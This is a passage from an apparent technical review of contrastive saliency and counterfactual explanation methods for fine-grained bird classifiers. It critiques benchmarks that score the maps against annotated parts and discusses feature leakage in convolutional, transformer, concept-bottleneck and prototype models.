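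Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, object that two cells can match well even when both lie outside the bird. Their method, WSAE-Net, uses a general segmentation model to outline the animal in each photograph and allows swaps only inside the outlines. It then ranks the original photograph's remaining cells with a LayerCAM map and starts with the highest. The number of swaps on CUB fell only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.8 with VGG-16 and from 3.2 to 3.0 with ResNet-50.

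Restricting swaps to the bird makes the explanations more plausible but may make them less faithful. If a classifier recognises gulls by the sea behind them, the user needs to see a swap of background cells, which this method cannot produce.

### Can a spliced grid explain a real photograph?

Vandenhende and colleagues describe swapping methods as "faithful by design" because they work with the original model's output. The second network affects the choice of swap but not the classifier's response to it. This is a good defence of the narrow claim that the classifier assigns the altered grid to Q.

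The classifier may respond differently to a real bird with that feature. Neighbouring cells in a deep layer depend on many of the same pixels, so changing the head in a photograph would alter many cells at once. Replacing one cell with a cell from another bird, while leaving its neighbours unchanged, may create a grid that no photograph could produce. A swapped "head" cell may also contain information about the rival's wing, so the swap may change more than the head.

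The pictures that accompany these explanations can hide the problem. Goyal and colleagues illustrate the swap by pasting the chosen region of one photograph onto the other, but the search uses only the feature grids. Running the classifier on the pasted picture would be a useful check, although the hard edges and mismatched poses could affect the result, as they do when replacement content fills a hidden region. In one respect, swapping is less disruptive than covering a region in black, because every cell it inserts comes from a real photograph.

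### Counterfactuals too small to see

Another approach avoids splicing by changing the pixels themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, search for a slightly altered photograph x′ that minimises

S_P(x′)² − S_Q(x′)² + γ × (mean squared change in the other logits), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first term pushes P's logit towards zero, the second pushes Q's logit away from zero, and the third keeps the other classes steady. The second term works as intended only if Q's logit starts positive. If it starts negative, the formula rewards making it more negative, which is evidence against Q.

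The altered photograph is only an intermediate step in this method, called CCE. For both photographs, a program combines the last feature maps with Grad-CAM weights for Q, but without the ReLU. If R(x) and R(x′) are the resulting grids, the two maps are

promoted = ReLU(R(x′) − R(x)), suppressed = ReLU(R(x) − R(x′)).

The promoted map shows where evidence for Q increased, and the suppressed map shows where it decreased. To reduce noise, the method averages the maps over five altered photographs, each from a different starting point, and averages R(x) over five noisy copies of the original. For a flamingo with a spoonbill as its rival, the promoted map highlights the head and the suppressed map highlights the body. Any feature that stays the same scores 0 in both maps, so the formula doesn't support Wang and colleagues' interpretation that the highlighted body means the two birds have similar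 bodies.

The more serious objection is that the change is too small. Wang and colleagues set ε to 2 for images with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, that allows a change of about 0.005 per value, little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A change this small can alter the prediction without visibly altering any part of the bird. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues therefore call the results "theoretically unconvincing". Wang and Vasconcelos had already warned that such perturbations usually push an image outside the space of natural images.

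Wang and colleagues look for the explanation in the change to the network's features rather than in the perturbation itself. This is reasonable, since the features can change a great deal even when the pixels hardly do. They also argue that the limit ε keeps the altered photograph close to the real data, but an image can be close to a real photograph without being a possible photograph itself. Adversarial examples, images altered to make a network misclassify them, are also very close to real ones. CCE shows where the network is easily pushed towards Q, which may not be the part of the original photograph that led the network to choose P.

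### FG-VCE: explaining a misclassified bird

Zhang and colleagues designed FG-VCE for photographs that the network misclassifies, where the natural class to compare with the prediction is the correct one. Like region swapping, it replaces cells in the feature grid with cells from other photographs, but it first decides which cell to replace.

It measures each cell's contribution with the approximate Shapley value that is really occlusion applied to features. The occlusion fades out along a Gaussian curve, so a cell at distance d from the centre loses the fraction

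G = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

With σ = 0.8, the value that Zhang and colleagues use, the central cell loses everything, the four cells next to it lose about 46% each, and the diagonal neighbours lose about 21% each. Each cell's score therefore includes part of its neighbours' effect, although Zhang and colleagues present this suppression as a way to separate the contributions of neighbouring cells. On a 7 by 7 grid, those neighbours may cover a large part of the bird.

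The method then alters the grid step by step:

1. Select the cell with the highest contribution.
2. Collect candidate replacements from 20 correctly classified photographs, keeping only the cells that contribute most to their own predictions.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest sum of its similarity to the original cell and the log probability of the correct class after the swap.
4. Recompute the contributions and repeat until the network predicts the correct class, or give up after 100 rounds.

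FG-VCE turns the result into two maps. Let h be the original grid, h* the grid that finally changes the prediction, and s and s* the contributions before and after. Then

invariant = s × ReLU(h − h*) / Σ ReLU(h − h*),

dominant = s* × ReLU(h* − h) / Σ ReLU(h* − h).

According to Zhang and colleagues, the invariant map shows what led the network to the wrong class, and the dominant map shows what supports the correct one. In their example, the network mistakes a cactus wren for a roadrunner (*Geococcyx*). The invariant map highlights the head and the dominant map highlights the foot, so they conclude that the head caused the mistake and the foot determines the correct class.

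The name "invariant" is misleading, because the map is nonzero only where the features changed. An unreplaced cell has h − h* = 0 and is dark in both maps, even if it strongly supported the wrong species. The maps therefore depend heavily on which cells the method replaced before the prediction changed. The search picks those cells by their contribution to the current prediction and does not check whether another cell would separate the two species better. It is also greedy, so it may miss a way to reach the correct class with fewer replacements.

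FG-VCE avoids CCE's invisible changes, and its similarity term discourages the stranger swaps produced by Goyal and colleagues' method, but it still relies on spliced grids. The wren example shows one set of replacements that would have corrected the mistake, but the differences it highlights may not be the reason for the mistake. Zhang and colleagues report good pixel-removal and compactness scores, but these don't establish whether they are.

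### Whose rival?

All these methods depend on the choice of the rival species, Q. On CUB, Goyal and colleagues found that the best cell to replace stayed the same 78% of the time when they used a different photograph of the same rival species, but only 42% of the time when they changed the species. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang and colleagues show maps that highlight an Andean siskin's wing, head or back, depending on which of three similar species is the rival.

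We would expect a contrastive map to change with the rival species, since a bird can differ from one species in its wing and from another in its head. A map that stayed the same for every plausible rival would be more worrying than one that changed. Such changes would be a flaw only in a map meant to show everything the network used. The high agreement between maps made with different photographs of the same rival is reassuring, because the comparison has hardly changed.

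Contrasting a predicted class with a very different one adds little to an explanation. Each ImageNet prediction can be contrasted with 999 other classes, but Prabhushankar and colleagues note that most of them produce the same explanation. For an image of a bull mastiff, asking "why not a golf ball?" or "why not a minibus?" should highlight the dog's face, while asking why it is not a boxer, a similar breed, highlights the snout. Miller likewise observes that people are more likely to ask "why a crow rather than a magpie?" than "why a crow rather than an emu?".

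Users often don't name a rival species, so the software has to choose one. Goyal and colleagues use either a random species or the one with the most similar attributes, while Vandenhende and colleagues use the species that the network most often confuses with P. These rules can produce different maps for the same photograph, so a contrastive map is hard to interpret unless the rival's name appears beside it.

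Averaging over several rivals, as Finer-CAM does by default, avoids an arbitrary choice of one but can hide which part separates the bird from each rival. Suppose a bird differs from one rival only in the wing, from a second only in the head and from a third only in the back, by 2 points in each case. With γ = 1, the map for each rival gives one part a score of 2. The average map gives all three parts 0.67, so it again highlights most of the bird.

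## Whether agreement with annotated parts shows that a map is right

For some pairs of species, people know where the difference lies, so they can check a contrastive map without looking inside the classifier. Suppose two species look the same except for the head, and a classifier reliably tells them apart. The classifier must be using information from the head, so a map that highlights the tail is wrong.

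The argument depends on photographs of the two species differing nowhere else and on the classifier identifying both species correctly. Two teams have used CUB's part and attribute labels to build benchmarks based on this argument, but these premises hold less well in both benchmarks than in the example.

### An answer key made from attributes

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark to compare CALM with other methods. It has five steps:

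1. List each species' attributes, using CUB's 312. The fish crow's list includes a black crown, a black wing and an "all-purpose" bill.
2. For a pair of species, keep the attributes that appear on one list but not on both. Mathematicians call this the symmetric difference.
3. Assign each remaining attribute to one of seven body parts. For the fish crow and the Brandt cormorant, this gives the head and the wing.
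4. In photographs of both species, find the keypoints of those parts and grow them into a mask by assigning each pixel to the nearest part.
5. Compute a map for each of the two species, subtract one from the other, ignore the sign, and check how well the result picks out the mask.

The benchmark covers only pairs that differ in at most three parts. There are 191 of them, about 1% of the 19,900 possible pairs.

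The score is pixel-wise average precision. At a given threshold, precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the map has selected. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the score. Kim and colleagues pool the pixels of all the photographs for a pair, then average over pairs:

| Method | One part differs | Two parts | Three parts | Mean |
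|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0% | 13.7% | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.0% | 15.1% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.8% | 15.5% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| CAM | 24.1% | 28.3% | 32.2% | 29.6% |
| CALM, marginal likelihood | 23.6% | 26.7% | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| CALM, EM | 30.4% | 33.3% | 36.3% | 34.3% |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a useless map would score. A map that ranks pixels at random would score about the share of all pixels that lie inside the masks, because its precision is close to that share at every threshold. Kim and colleagues don't report this share, but it should grow with the number of differing parts, which may be why every method's score rises from left to right.

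For a rough calculation, suppose the seven parts were equal in size. If the masks divided up the whole photograph, a random ranking would score 14.3%, 28.6% and 42.9% in the three columns. CALM scores lower than this in the third column, so the masks probably stop at or near the bird's outline. A random ranking would then score less, but a map that filled the bird evenly and left the background dark would get exactly the three scores above. Its mean over the 191 pairs would be 33.4%, almost level with CALM's 34.3%.

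Real parts are unequal, so the true figure could be well above or below this. But a silhouette of the bird shows nothing about how the classifier chose between two species. Until someone reports the silhouette's score, we can't tell how much of CALM's result comes from finding the right part and how much from finding the bird.

CALM's lead of 4.7 points over CAM doesn't depend on a baseline, but it has several possible causes. One is that CALM's maps come from a retrained classifier, which may itself rely more on the annotated parts. Another is that CAM's maps are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the subtraction, whereas CALM's values are already probabilities. In the toy classifier with four regions, the rescaled maps for species A and B are 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Their absolute differences are 0.5, 0.33, 0.17, 0, so the breast and the wing get credit although neither separates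 the species. Subtracting before rescaling would have given credit only to the head.

Ignoring the sign also makes the test more lenient, because a map that showed the crow's features as evidence for the cormorant, and the cormorant's as evidence for the crow, would get the same score as the correct map.

The first premise can easily fail, as the crow and the cormorant show. A cormorant is a seabird with a long neck and webbed feet, and photographs of it often include water. CUB's attributes cover overall size and shape, but these belong to no single part, and no attribute describes the scenery. A classifier could tell many photographs of cormorants from those of crows by the water alone. A faithful map would then highlight the water and score very badly on the benchmark.

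### SCOUT's benchmark and the 80% rule

Wang and Vasconcelos use all 15 CUB parts and allow for variation within a species. For each species and part, they compute a probability distribution over attributes, such as how often the throat is white or black. They compare the distributions φ of two species, a and b, with

α = exp(KL(φₐ‖φ_b) + KL(φ_b‖φₐ)), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the throat is always either white or black, and is white in 90% of cases for one species and 10% for the other, α is about 34. With 60% and 40%, α is about 1.2, and for identical distributions it is 1.

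Each of the about 300,000 combinations of a part and two species gets a value of α, and the 80% with the highest values count as true differences. The test then checks which keypoints fall inside the region that a method highlights. Recall is the share of the pair's true differences that the region contains, and precision should be the share of parts in the region that are true differences.

Simulated users choose the rival species. "Beginners" pick one at random, while "advanced users" pick the species that AlexNet, a small and older network, predicts for the photograph, which is usually a similar one. In the main comparison, SCOUT and the region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues each highlight an area the size of one cell in the feature grid:

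| Network and user | Precision, Goyal and colleagues | Precision, SCOUT | Recall, Goyal and colleagues | Recall, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, beginner | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| VGG-16, advanced | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, beginner | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, advanced | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The 80% rule largely determines the beginners' precision. If the rival is random and 80% of all combinations count as true, a part chosen at random will be correct about 80% of the time, though the exact rate depends on which parts are visible in the photographs. SCOUT's 0.84 is slightly better than chance, and the swapping method's 0.76 is slightly worse. Wang and Vasconcelos justify the rule by noting that most parts do differ between most species. That is probably true, but it means the test does little to distinguish an informed choice of part from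 a random one.

The base rate for advanced users must be lower, since similar species differ in fewer parts, but the paper doesn't give it. Relative to the base rates, SCOUT's 0.64 could easily be a better result than its 0.84. The advanced base rate would be the most useful number to have, because the advanced setting is closer to what people want from a contrastive map.

The printed formula for precision is mistakenly the one for recall, since it divides the number of true parts in the region by the number of true parts for the pair. The mistake is probably only in the text. The reported precision can't have come from this formula, because a single cell could hardly contain 84% of a bird's differing parts.

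A more serious problem is that the precision calculation must leave out regions without any keypoint, so highlighting a patch of sky doesn't lower a method's precision. There are at most 15 true parts, so the swapping method's recall of 0.02 with VGG-16 means that its regions contained at most about 0.3 true keypoints on average. Well over half of them must have contained none, and a precision of 0.76 is possible only if those regions were not counted.

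Wang and Vasconcelos also measure whether the regions highlighted in the two photographs contain the same parts. The overlap is low for single cells, between 0.14 and 0.16 for SCOUT, but can reach 0.5 when the regions cover 10% of the image with VGG-16 or 20% with ResNet-50. They take this as a sign that the regions match semantically. But larger regions contain more parts, so they overlap more by chance. Two regions that each covered the whole bird would match almost perfectly.

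### Counting keypoints

Vandenhende and colleagues use a simpler measure, Near-KP, the percentage of selected cells that contain a keypoint. They treat it as a stand-in for how often a method selects cells that can explain the difference between the species. However, any keypoint counts, even one on a part that the two species share. For the first swap on CUB with VGG-16, their method scored 73.5%, SCOUT 68.1% and the method of Goyal and colleagues 67.8%.

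With ResNet-50, SCOUT scored 43.0% and the swapping method 61.4%. This reverses the order that Wang and Vasconcelos found with the same type of network. Near-KP counts empty cells as failures and precision ignores them, but this difference can't fully explain the reversal, because SCOUT also had the higher recall in the earlier test. The two teams also chose rivals differently and trained their own classifiers, and a ranking that flips under such changes is weak evidence about the methods.

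Near-KP also depends on where the annotators put their points. On Stanford Dogs with VGG-16, the three scores fall to 49.8%, 41.7% and 42.6%. CUB has keypoints on the back, belly, breast and nape, but the dogs' keypoints are all on the head, legs and tail. If a classifier recognises a breed by the pattern on the dog's flank, the correct cell may well contain no keypoint.

A second check by Vandenhende and colleagues is closer to the original argument. After the first swap, they identify the attribute that contributed most to the change, such as beak colour, and test whether only one of the two species has it. This was true 74.5% of the time for their method, 67.0% for the method of Goyal and colleagues, and 46.7% for SCOUT. However, the result depends on a separately trained part detector and a set of attribute classifiers, and again lacks a chance rate.

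Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat covering fewer keypoints as better. They compare 50 FG-VCE explanations with and without Gaussian suppression of neighbouring cells. With suppression, the maps cover fewer pixels and fewer keypoints, which they take as evidence of finer detail. By this measure, a map that highlighted only empty sky would score best, so they exclude maps that contain no keypoint. As a result, readers can't tell how often the maps missed every labelled part.

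### The pointing game

Another popular test, the pointing game, uses only the highest-scoring pixel of each map. If that pixel lies inside the annotated region, the map counts as a hit, and the method's score is the percentage of its maps that are hits.

Even this simple rule has a loophole when several pixels tie for the highest value. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) breaks ties at random, because a uniform map would score 100% if any tied pixel inside the region counted as a hit.

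The chance rate is the share of the image that the region covers, and it can vary widely. In the experiments of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Grad-CAM hit 89.0% of the objects in everyday photographs but only 19.9% of the tumours in brain scans. The objects filled 44.4% of the image on average and the tumours 3.3%, so Grad-CAM's hit rate was about twice the chance rate on the photographs and six times the chance rate on the scans.

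They also report lift, which corrects for the region's size. Lift is the share of the map's total brightness inside the region divided by the share of the image that the region occupies. A uniform map has a lift of 1. For an object that fills 44.4% of the image, even a perfect map can't exceed 2.25.

However, lift doesn't correct for position. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle, so a blob at the centre of every picture would do better than chance on both measures. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that saliency benchmarks have long corrected for this centre bias. It also warns that a handful of example maps isn't enough for readers to tell an informative map from a fixed guess about where things usually are.

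A map can point to the annotated region and still hardly depend on what the classifier has learned. Of the eight existing methods that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested on brain scans, LayerCAM hit the tumour most often (30.7%), but its maps barely changed when the team randomised the final classification layer. The team therefore considers LayerCAM's pointing score weak evidence of a good explanation.

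### Finding the bird is a different task

Many of these tests use the whole object as the annotated region. This suits object localisation, which means finding the bird's full extent using only species labels for training, but it is a much less suitable test of attribution because the classifier may need only the head.

Kim and colleagues tested both tasks on CUB. For the second, they drew boxes around the bright areas of each map and measured how well the best box matched the annotated one:

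| Method | Finding the differing parts | Finding the whole bird |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, EM | 34.3% | 52.5% |
| CAM | 29.6% | 61.1% |
| CALM, marginal likelihood | 27.3% | 61.3% |

The order is exactly reversed. The differences in the last column are averages over three network types, and they vary by type. With a ResNet, CAM's lead over the EM version was only 2.7 points.

The EM version scores lower at locating birds because its maps often mark one small part. Summing its maps for all 200 species raised its score from 52.5% to 65.4%, since different species' maps highlight different parts and together they cover the bird. The summed map outlines the bird better, but it is a worse explanation because it no longer concerns any particular species. Anyone choosing an attribution method for CUB by box score would have rejected the version that agreed best with the differing parts.

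### When the classifier uses something else

Better baselines and smaller targets would improve these tests, but they wouldn't remove the main difficulty. When a map disagrees with the annotated part, we can't tell from the score whether the map is wrong or the classifier relies on something other than that part.

A faithful map will score badly on agreement with annotated parts if the classifier uses the background, a different part that goes with the species just as reliably, or a texture that nobody labelled. A short program that colours in the annotated parts of every bird would score perfectly without ever running the classifier.

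Medical images provide a possible example of a faithful map that gets a lower score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that their maps had a median lift of 4.20 for meningiomas but only 1.73 for gliomas, although the two kinds of tumour occupy similar areas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the annotated outline. The classifier may be using that swelling, but the team didn't test this explanation, and the lift score alone can't confirm it.

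When methods are compared on the same classifier, every map explains the same behavior, but agreement with annotated parts is a fair test only if the classifier uses those parts. If it uses the sea in the background instead, the most faithful method ranks last.

The original argument still has some force for accurate classifiers. A network that separates 200 bird species with about 80% accuracy is unlikely to do so from scenery alone, so the birds' markings probably matter in many photographs. If a method's maps moved from the head to the wing whenever the rival species changed from one with a different head to one with a different wing, that would be hard to dismiss as luck. But the published scores are averaged over pairs of species, so they don't show whether the maps do this.

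### Measuring location and faithfulness together

Two studies from 2026 measure both agreement with annotations and the effect of removing pixels. Removal tests have their own problems, but they at least involve the classifier's output.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour. One had ordinary training, and the other had an added penalty that encouraged its Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. Neither used tumour outlines for training.

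| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumour, but the three removal measures gave conflicting results on whether the maps had become more faithful. The changes in the insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so the study doesn't show that faithfulness fell. It supports Akter and colleagues' narrower conclusion that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness.

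A classifier might not need the tumour in their scans, because earlier work had found that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from other information, such as which slice of the brain the image shows. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the brightest pixel in their maps fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Either the maps were poor or the networks were using other parts of the image, and we can't tell which from the annotations.

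The comparison is also limited because the penalty changed the classifier as well as its maps. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) provides results on CUB that allow a comparison of two map methods on the same network. Kibria and Lafond were studying whether training a vision transformer on captions changes what it attends to. They explained each network with attention rollout, which ignores the class, and with a version that weights attention by the gradient of the class score.

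Their main part measure is the keypoint emphasis ratio, which divides the average brightness in small circles around the keypoints by the average brightness of the rest of the bird. A map that covers the bird evenly scores 1, which provides a useful baseline. However, the ratio depends on the size of the circles. For one network and method, widening them raised the ratio from 1.08 to 1.23, presumably because little more than the bird's edges remained for comparison.

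For the networks trained on species labels alone, the results were:

| Network and method | Keypoint emphasis (higher is better) | Share on background (lower is better) | Removing brightest patches first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, rollout | 1.10 | 61% | 0.120 |
| ViT-B/16, gradient-weighted | 1.13 | 69% | 0.176 |
| ViT-L/16, rollout | 1.05 | 69% | 0.181 |
| ViT-L/16, gradient-weighted | 1.20 | 65% | 0.143 |

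On the smaller network, ViT-B/16, the gradient-weighted maps agreed better with the keypoints but did worse on the removal test. They also put more of their brightness on the background, so the two measures of location gave opposite results. On the larger ViT-L/16, the gradient-weighted maps did better on all three measures. The networks trained on captions showed the same pattern. Agreement with keypoints therefore predicted the removal result correctly only for the larger networks.

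Rollout's maps score above 1, so they favour the annotated parts even though they don't depend on the species in question. Some preference for keypoints evidently comes from finding the bird's conspicuous features.

### What would settle it

Benchmarks could remove some of the uncertainty with little extra work. They could report the scores of a random ranking, an evenly filled outline of the bird and a fixed blob at the centre of the image, and they could count maps that miss every keypoint as failures.

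A stronger control would use two rivals for the same photograph, one that differs from the bird in the head and one that differs in the wing, and score each map against both masks. An outline or a central blob is the same map for both rivals, so it could not consistently match the correct rival's mask better. If a method's maps did so, that would show that they contain information about the particular pair.

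That still wouldn't show that the classifier uses the highlighted part. To test this, researchers would have to alter the head, the wing and the background separately, keep the rest of the photograph fixed, and measure how much each change shifts the difference between the two logits. They could then rank the attribution methods by how well their maps match these measured effects. If this ranking agreed with the one from part annotations across several classifiers, including some that rely on the background, the annotations would be a reasonable shortcut. If the rankings agreed only for classifiers that use the annotated parts, researchers would have to find out what a classifier uses, which the maps are supposed to reveal, before they could trust the benchmark.

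## Whether the features at a part's location describe that part

If a map highlights the wing when only the head separates two species, the classifier may still be using the head, because the features at the wing's location may contain information about the head. Researchers call this leakage. A map drawn on a grid of deep features colours each cell's location in the image, so it can mislead whenever a cell's value depends on pixels elsewhere.

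In the toy classifier with four regions, the head adds 3 to the logit of species A and the wing adds 1. Suppose an extra layer mixes these two cells, so that each keeps half of its own evidence and receives half of the other's. Both cells now contain 2, so a class activation map shows the head and the wing as equally bright. The map still satisfies completeness, but hiding the head's pixels would lower the logit by 3, while hiding the wing's would lower it by only 1. Subtracting the map for species B doesn't fix this. The head's pixels add 2 more to A's logit than to B's, and mixing splits that difference evenly between the two cells. The wing therefore appears to help separate the species, even though its pixels contribute equally to both logits.

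Convolutional networks mix information from different parts through their receptive fields, although distant pixels usually have less influence than nearby ones. In a transformer, attention between two patches can depend more on their content than on their distance, so the features at a wing patch may draw more on the head than on the feathers beside it. Training on species labels does little to discourage this mixing, because the loss doesn't depend on which location's features contain the evidence.

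### Predicting the head from the wing

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured leakage by testing how well the features at one part predict the attributes of another. They divided each bird into parts with PDiscoFormer, an earlier model by members of the same team, and matched these parts to seven regions built from CUB's keypoints. They then averaged a frozen network's features within each part and trained a linear layer to predict 248 attributes from these averages, including the attributes of other parts.

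The part specificity of region g is

PS(g) = (average mAP from the parts matching g) − (average mAP from the other parts),

where mAP is the mean average precision for g's attributes. The overall score is the average over regions. If wing features predict head attributes as well as head features do, the wing does nothing to raise the head's specificity.

A low score may also reflect real correlations between parts. Birds with black heads may often have black wings, for example, and a wing can then predict the head's colour without any leakage. Aniraj and colleagues separate the two causes by masking each part in two ways:

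- **Late masking** runs the whole photograph through the network, then keeps only the features inside the part's mask.
- **Early masking** applies the mask to the image patches from the first layer on, so that a part's patches never exchange information with the rest of the bird.

Real correlations are present in both cases, but only late masking allows leakage. A higher specificity under early masking is therefore evidence of leakage. The team compared the two on birds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using vision transformers:

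| Network | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |

The clearest example is DINOv3, which was trained on unlabeled images. With late masking, its wing features predicted head attributes almost as well as its head features did, and vice versa. With early masking, there was a larger gap between how well the right part's features and the wrong part's features predicted an attribute.

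Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase on CUB as about threefold. Only DINOv3's increase is larger, and the others range from 1.2-fold to 2.5-fold. Two other networks, SelfPatch and SAM, lack the summary token that early masking needs. Their late-masked scores on CUB were 0.047 and 0.017.

Even the early-masked scores are low on CUB, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are more strongly correlated than facial attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling. Much of the success in predicting the head from features at the wing may therefore come from this correlation rather than from leakage. The face results are stronger evidence of leakage, since isolating the parts raised specificity by a factor of 4 to 15.

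These networks had never processed isolated parts, so early masking may have changed the scores simply because the input was unfamiliar. In a separate experiment, the team trained a network with isolated parts. On CUB, its part specificity was 0.056, compared with 0.035 for an ordinary version, and its mAP for attributes was 34.2%, compared with 34.7%, so isolation removed little useful information about the birds. On CelebA, however, mAP fell from 72.0% to 63.5%.

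### Attribute scores that depend on the wrong part

Part specificity shows which information is available at a location, but a classifier might not use that information. Concept bottleneck models allow a closer test because they first score named attributes, such as a black bill, and then predict the species from those scores.

Saralajew and colleagues varied the receptive field of such a model and measured how accurately a linear classifier could name the species from its attribute scores alone. The accuracy was 72% with ResNet-50, 43% with 33-pixel patches, 32% with 17-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. With the annotated attributes, accuracy was only 37.5%, so the ResNet's scores evidently contained a lot of other information about the species, much of it from outside a small patch. Small patches also made the attributes harder to recognise, and changing the network may have had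 other effects, so the drop from 72% to 43% doesn't measure leakage alone.

A small receptive field doesn't ensure that a score depends on the right part. The 33-pixel model was biased towards the head, though training on per-image labels instead of species-level ones weakened that bias. The share of attributes with activations near the correct part (within 15% of the length of the bird's bounding-box diagonal) fell from 80% to 59% for the head and rose from 18% to 46% for the body. With per-image labels, it was only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

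This model used the head as a proxy for other parts, so a faithful map of its "wing colour" score should highlight the head. The model's bias toward the head can't come from distant features leaking into a patch.

In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that an attribute describes. In the 33-pixel model, this lowered the attribute's score by 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. In a concept embedding model, which also passes extra features to the species classifier, the difference was only 0.017. The two models use different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. But blurring the part changed the concept embedding model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases and barely changed its attribute scores, so those scores must depend mostly on something other than the named part, whether through leakage or a proxy.

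Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured how much of an attribute's map falls on the corresponding part:

EPG = (positive map values inside the part's region) / (all positive map values).

The six concept models tested on CUB were all built on ResNet-50. With Grad-CAM, the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.40, so most of the brightness lay outside the correct region. Five of the six models still had attribute accuracies of at least 95%.

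EPG can be low without leakage, since a coarse grid spreads brightness beyond a small part even if the features are local. It can also be high despite leakage, because the cell over the bill may contain information about the wing. EPG also depends heavily on the choice of map. Guided Grad-CAM scored between 0.53 and 0.68, perhaps partly because guided backpropagation draws the bird's edges even when the weights are random. Gradient-times-input, which produces a map directly on the pixels, scored only 0.22 to 0.29. Its ranking of the six models had a correlation of −0.03 with Grad-CAM's, so even which model appears to have the best-placed evidence depends on the map.

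A test called SUB uses synthetic birds with one attribute replaced by another, so it doesn't need maps. Alshami and colleagues found that the six models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images and correctly rejected the old one in 50% to 61%. This is consistent with the attribute scores relying heavily on the bird's overall resemblance to a known species.

### Prototype pictures that miss the bird

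Prototype models such as ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain a prediction by displaying a patch of the photograph beside a similar patch from a training image. They compare the features in each grid cell with stored feature vectors called prototypes. To display the matching patch, they enlarge the grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. This assumes that the pixels responsible for a match lie under the matching cell.

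Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, instead traced the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. They used SmoothGrad multiplied by the image and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for these models. With ProtoTree on CUB, the results differed sharply:

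| How the patch is located | Prototypes that seem to show background | Test patches that seem to show background |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged grid | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| SmoothGrad times image | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| PRP | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A patch counted as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird's outline. Someone looking at ProtoTree's own pictures could easily conclude that the model relied on branches and sky.

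The team checked the locations by removing up to 2% of the image, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. Averaged over the removal curve, the prototypes' similarity scores stayed at 98% of their original value with the enlarged grid, compared with about 77% with PRP. The enlarged grid had therefore largely missed the pixels that mattered to the scores. The exact share of background prototypes is less certain, because SmoothGrad and PRP give different results and relevance propagation tends to give more weight to the strongly activated pixels of the main object.

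The problem was much smaller for ProtoPNet on images cropped to the bird. With ResNet-50, 2.0% of its prototypes seemed to show background on the enlarged grid, and 1.3% did with PRP. Cropping leaves less background for a misplaced patch to land on, but such a patch could still show the wrong part of the bird.

The removal curves also suggest that a cell can depend mainly on a small area despite its large receptive field. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, removing less than 2% of the image, about the area of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid, cut the average similarity by more than 80%. For ProtoTree, the same drop required removing about 7%. However, the removed pixels need not lie directly under the cell.

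### Keeping the parts apart

Several recent models give each part its own score, which seems to make a separate attribution map unnecessary. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested whether such models depend on leakage by processing each part or region using only its own patches. They did this first with the trained weights unchanged and then after retraining the last layers under the same restriction. On CUB, the species accuracies were:

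| Model | Original | Parts isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| ProtoPNet, transformer version | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
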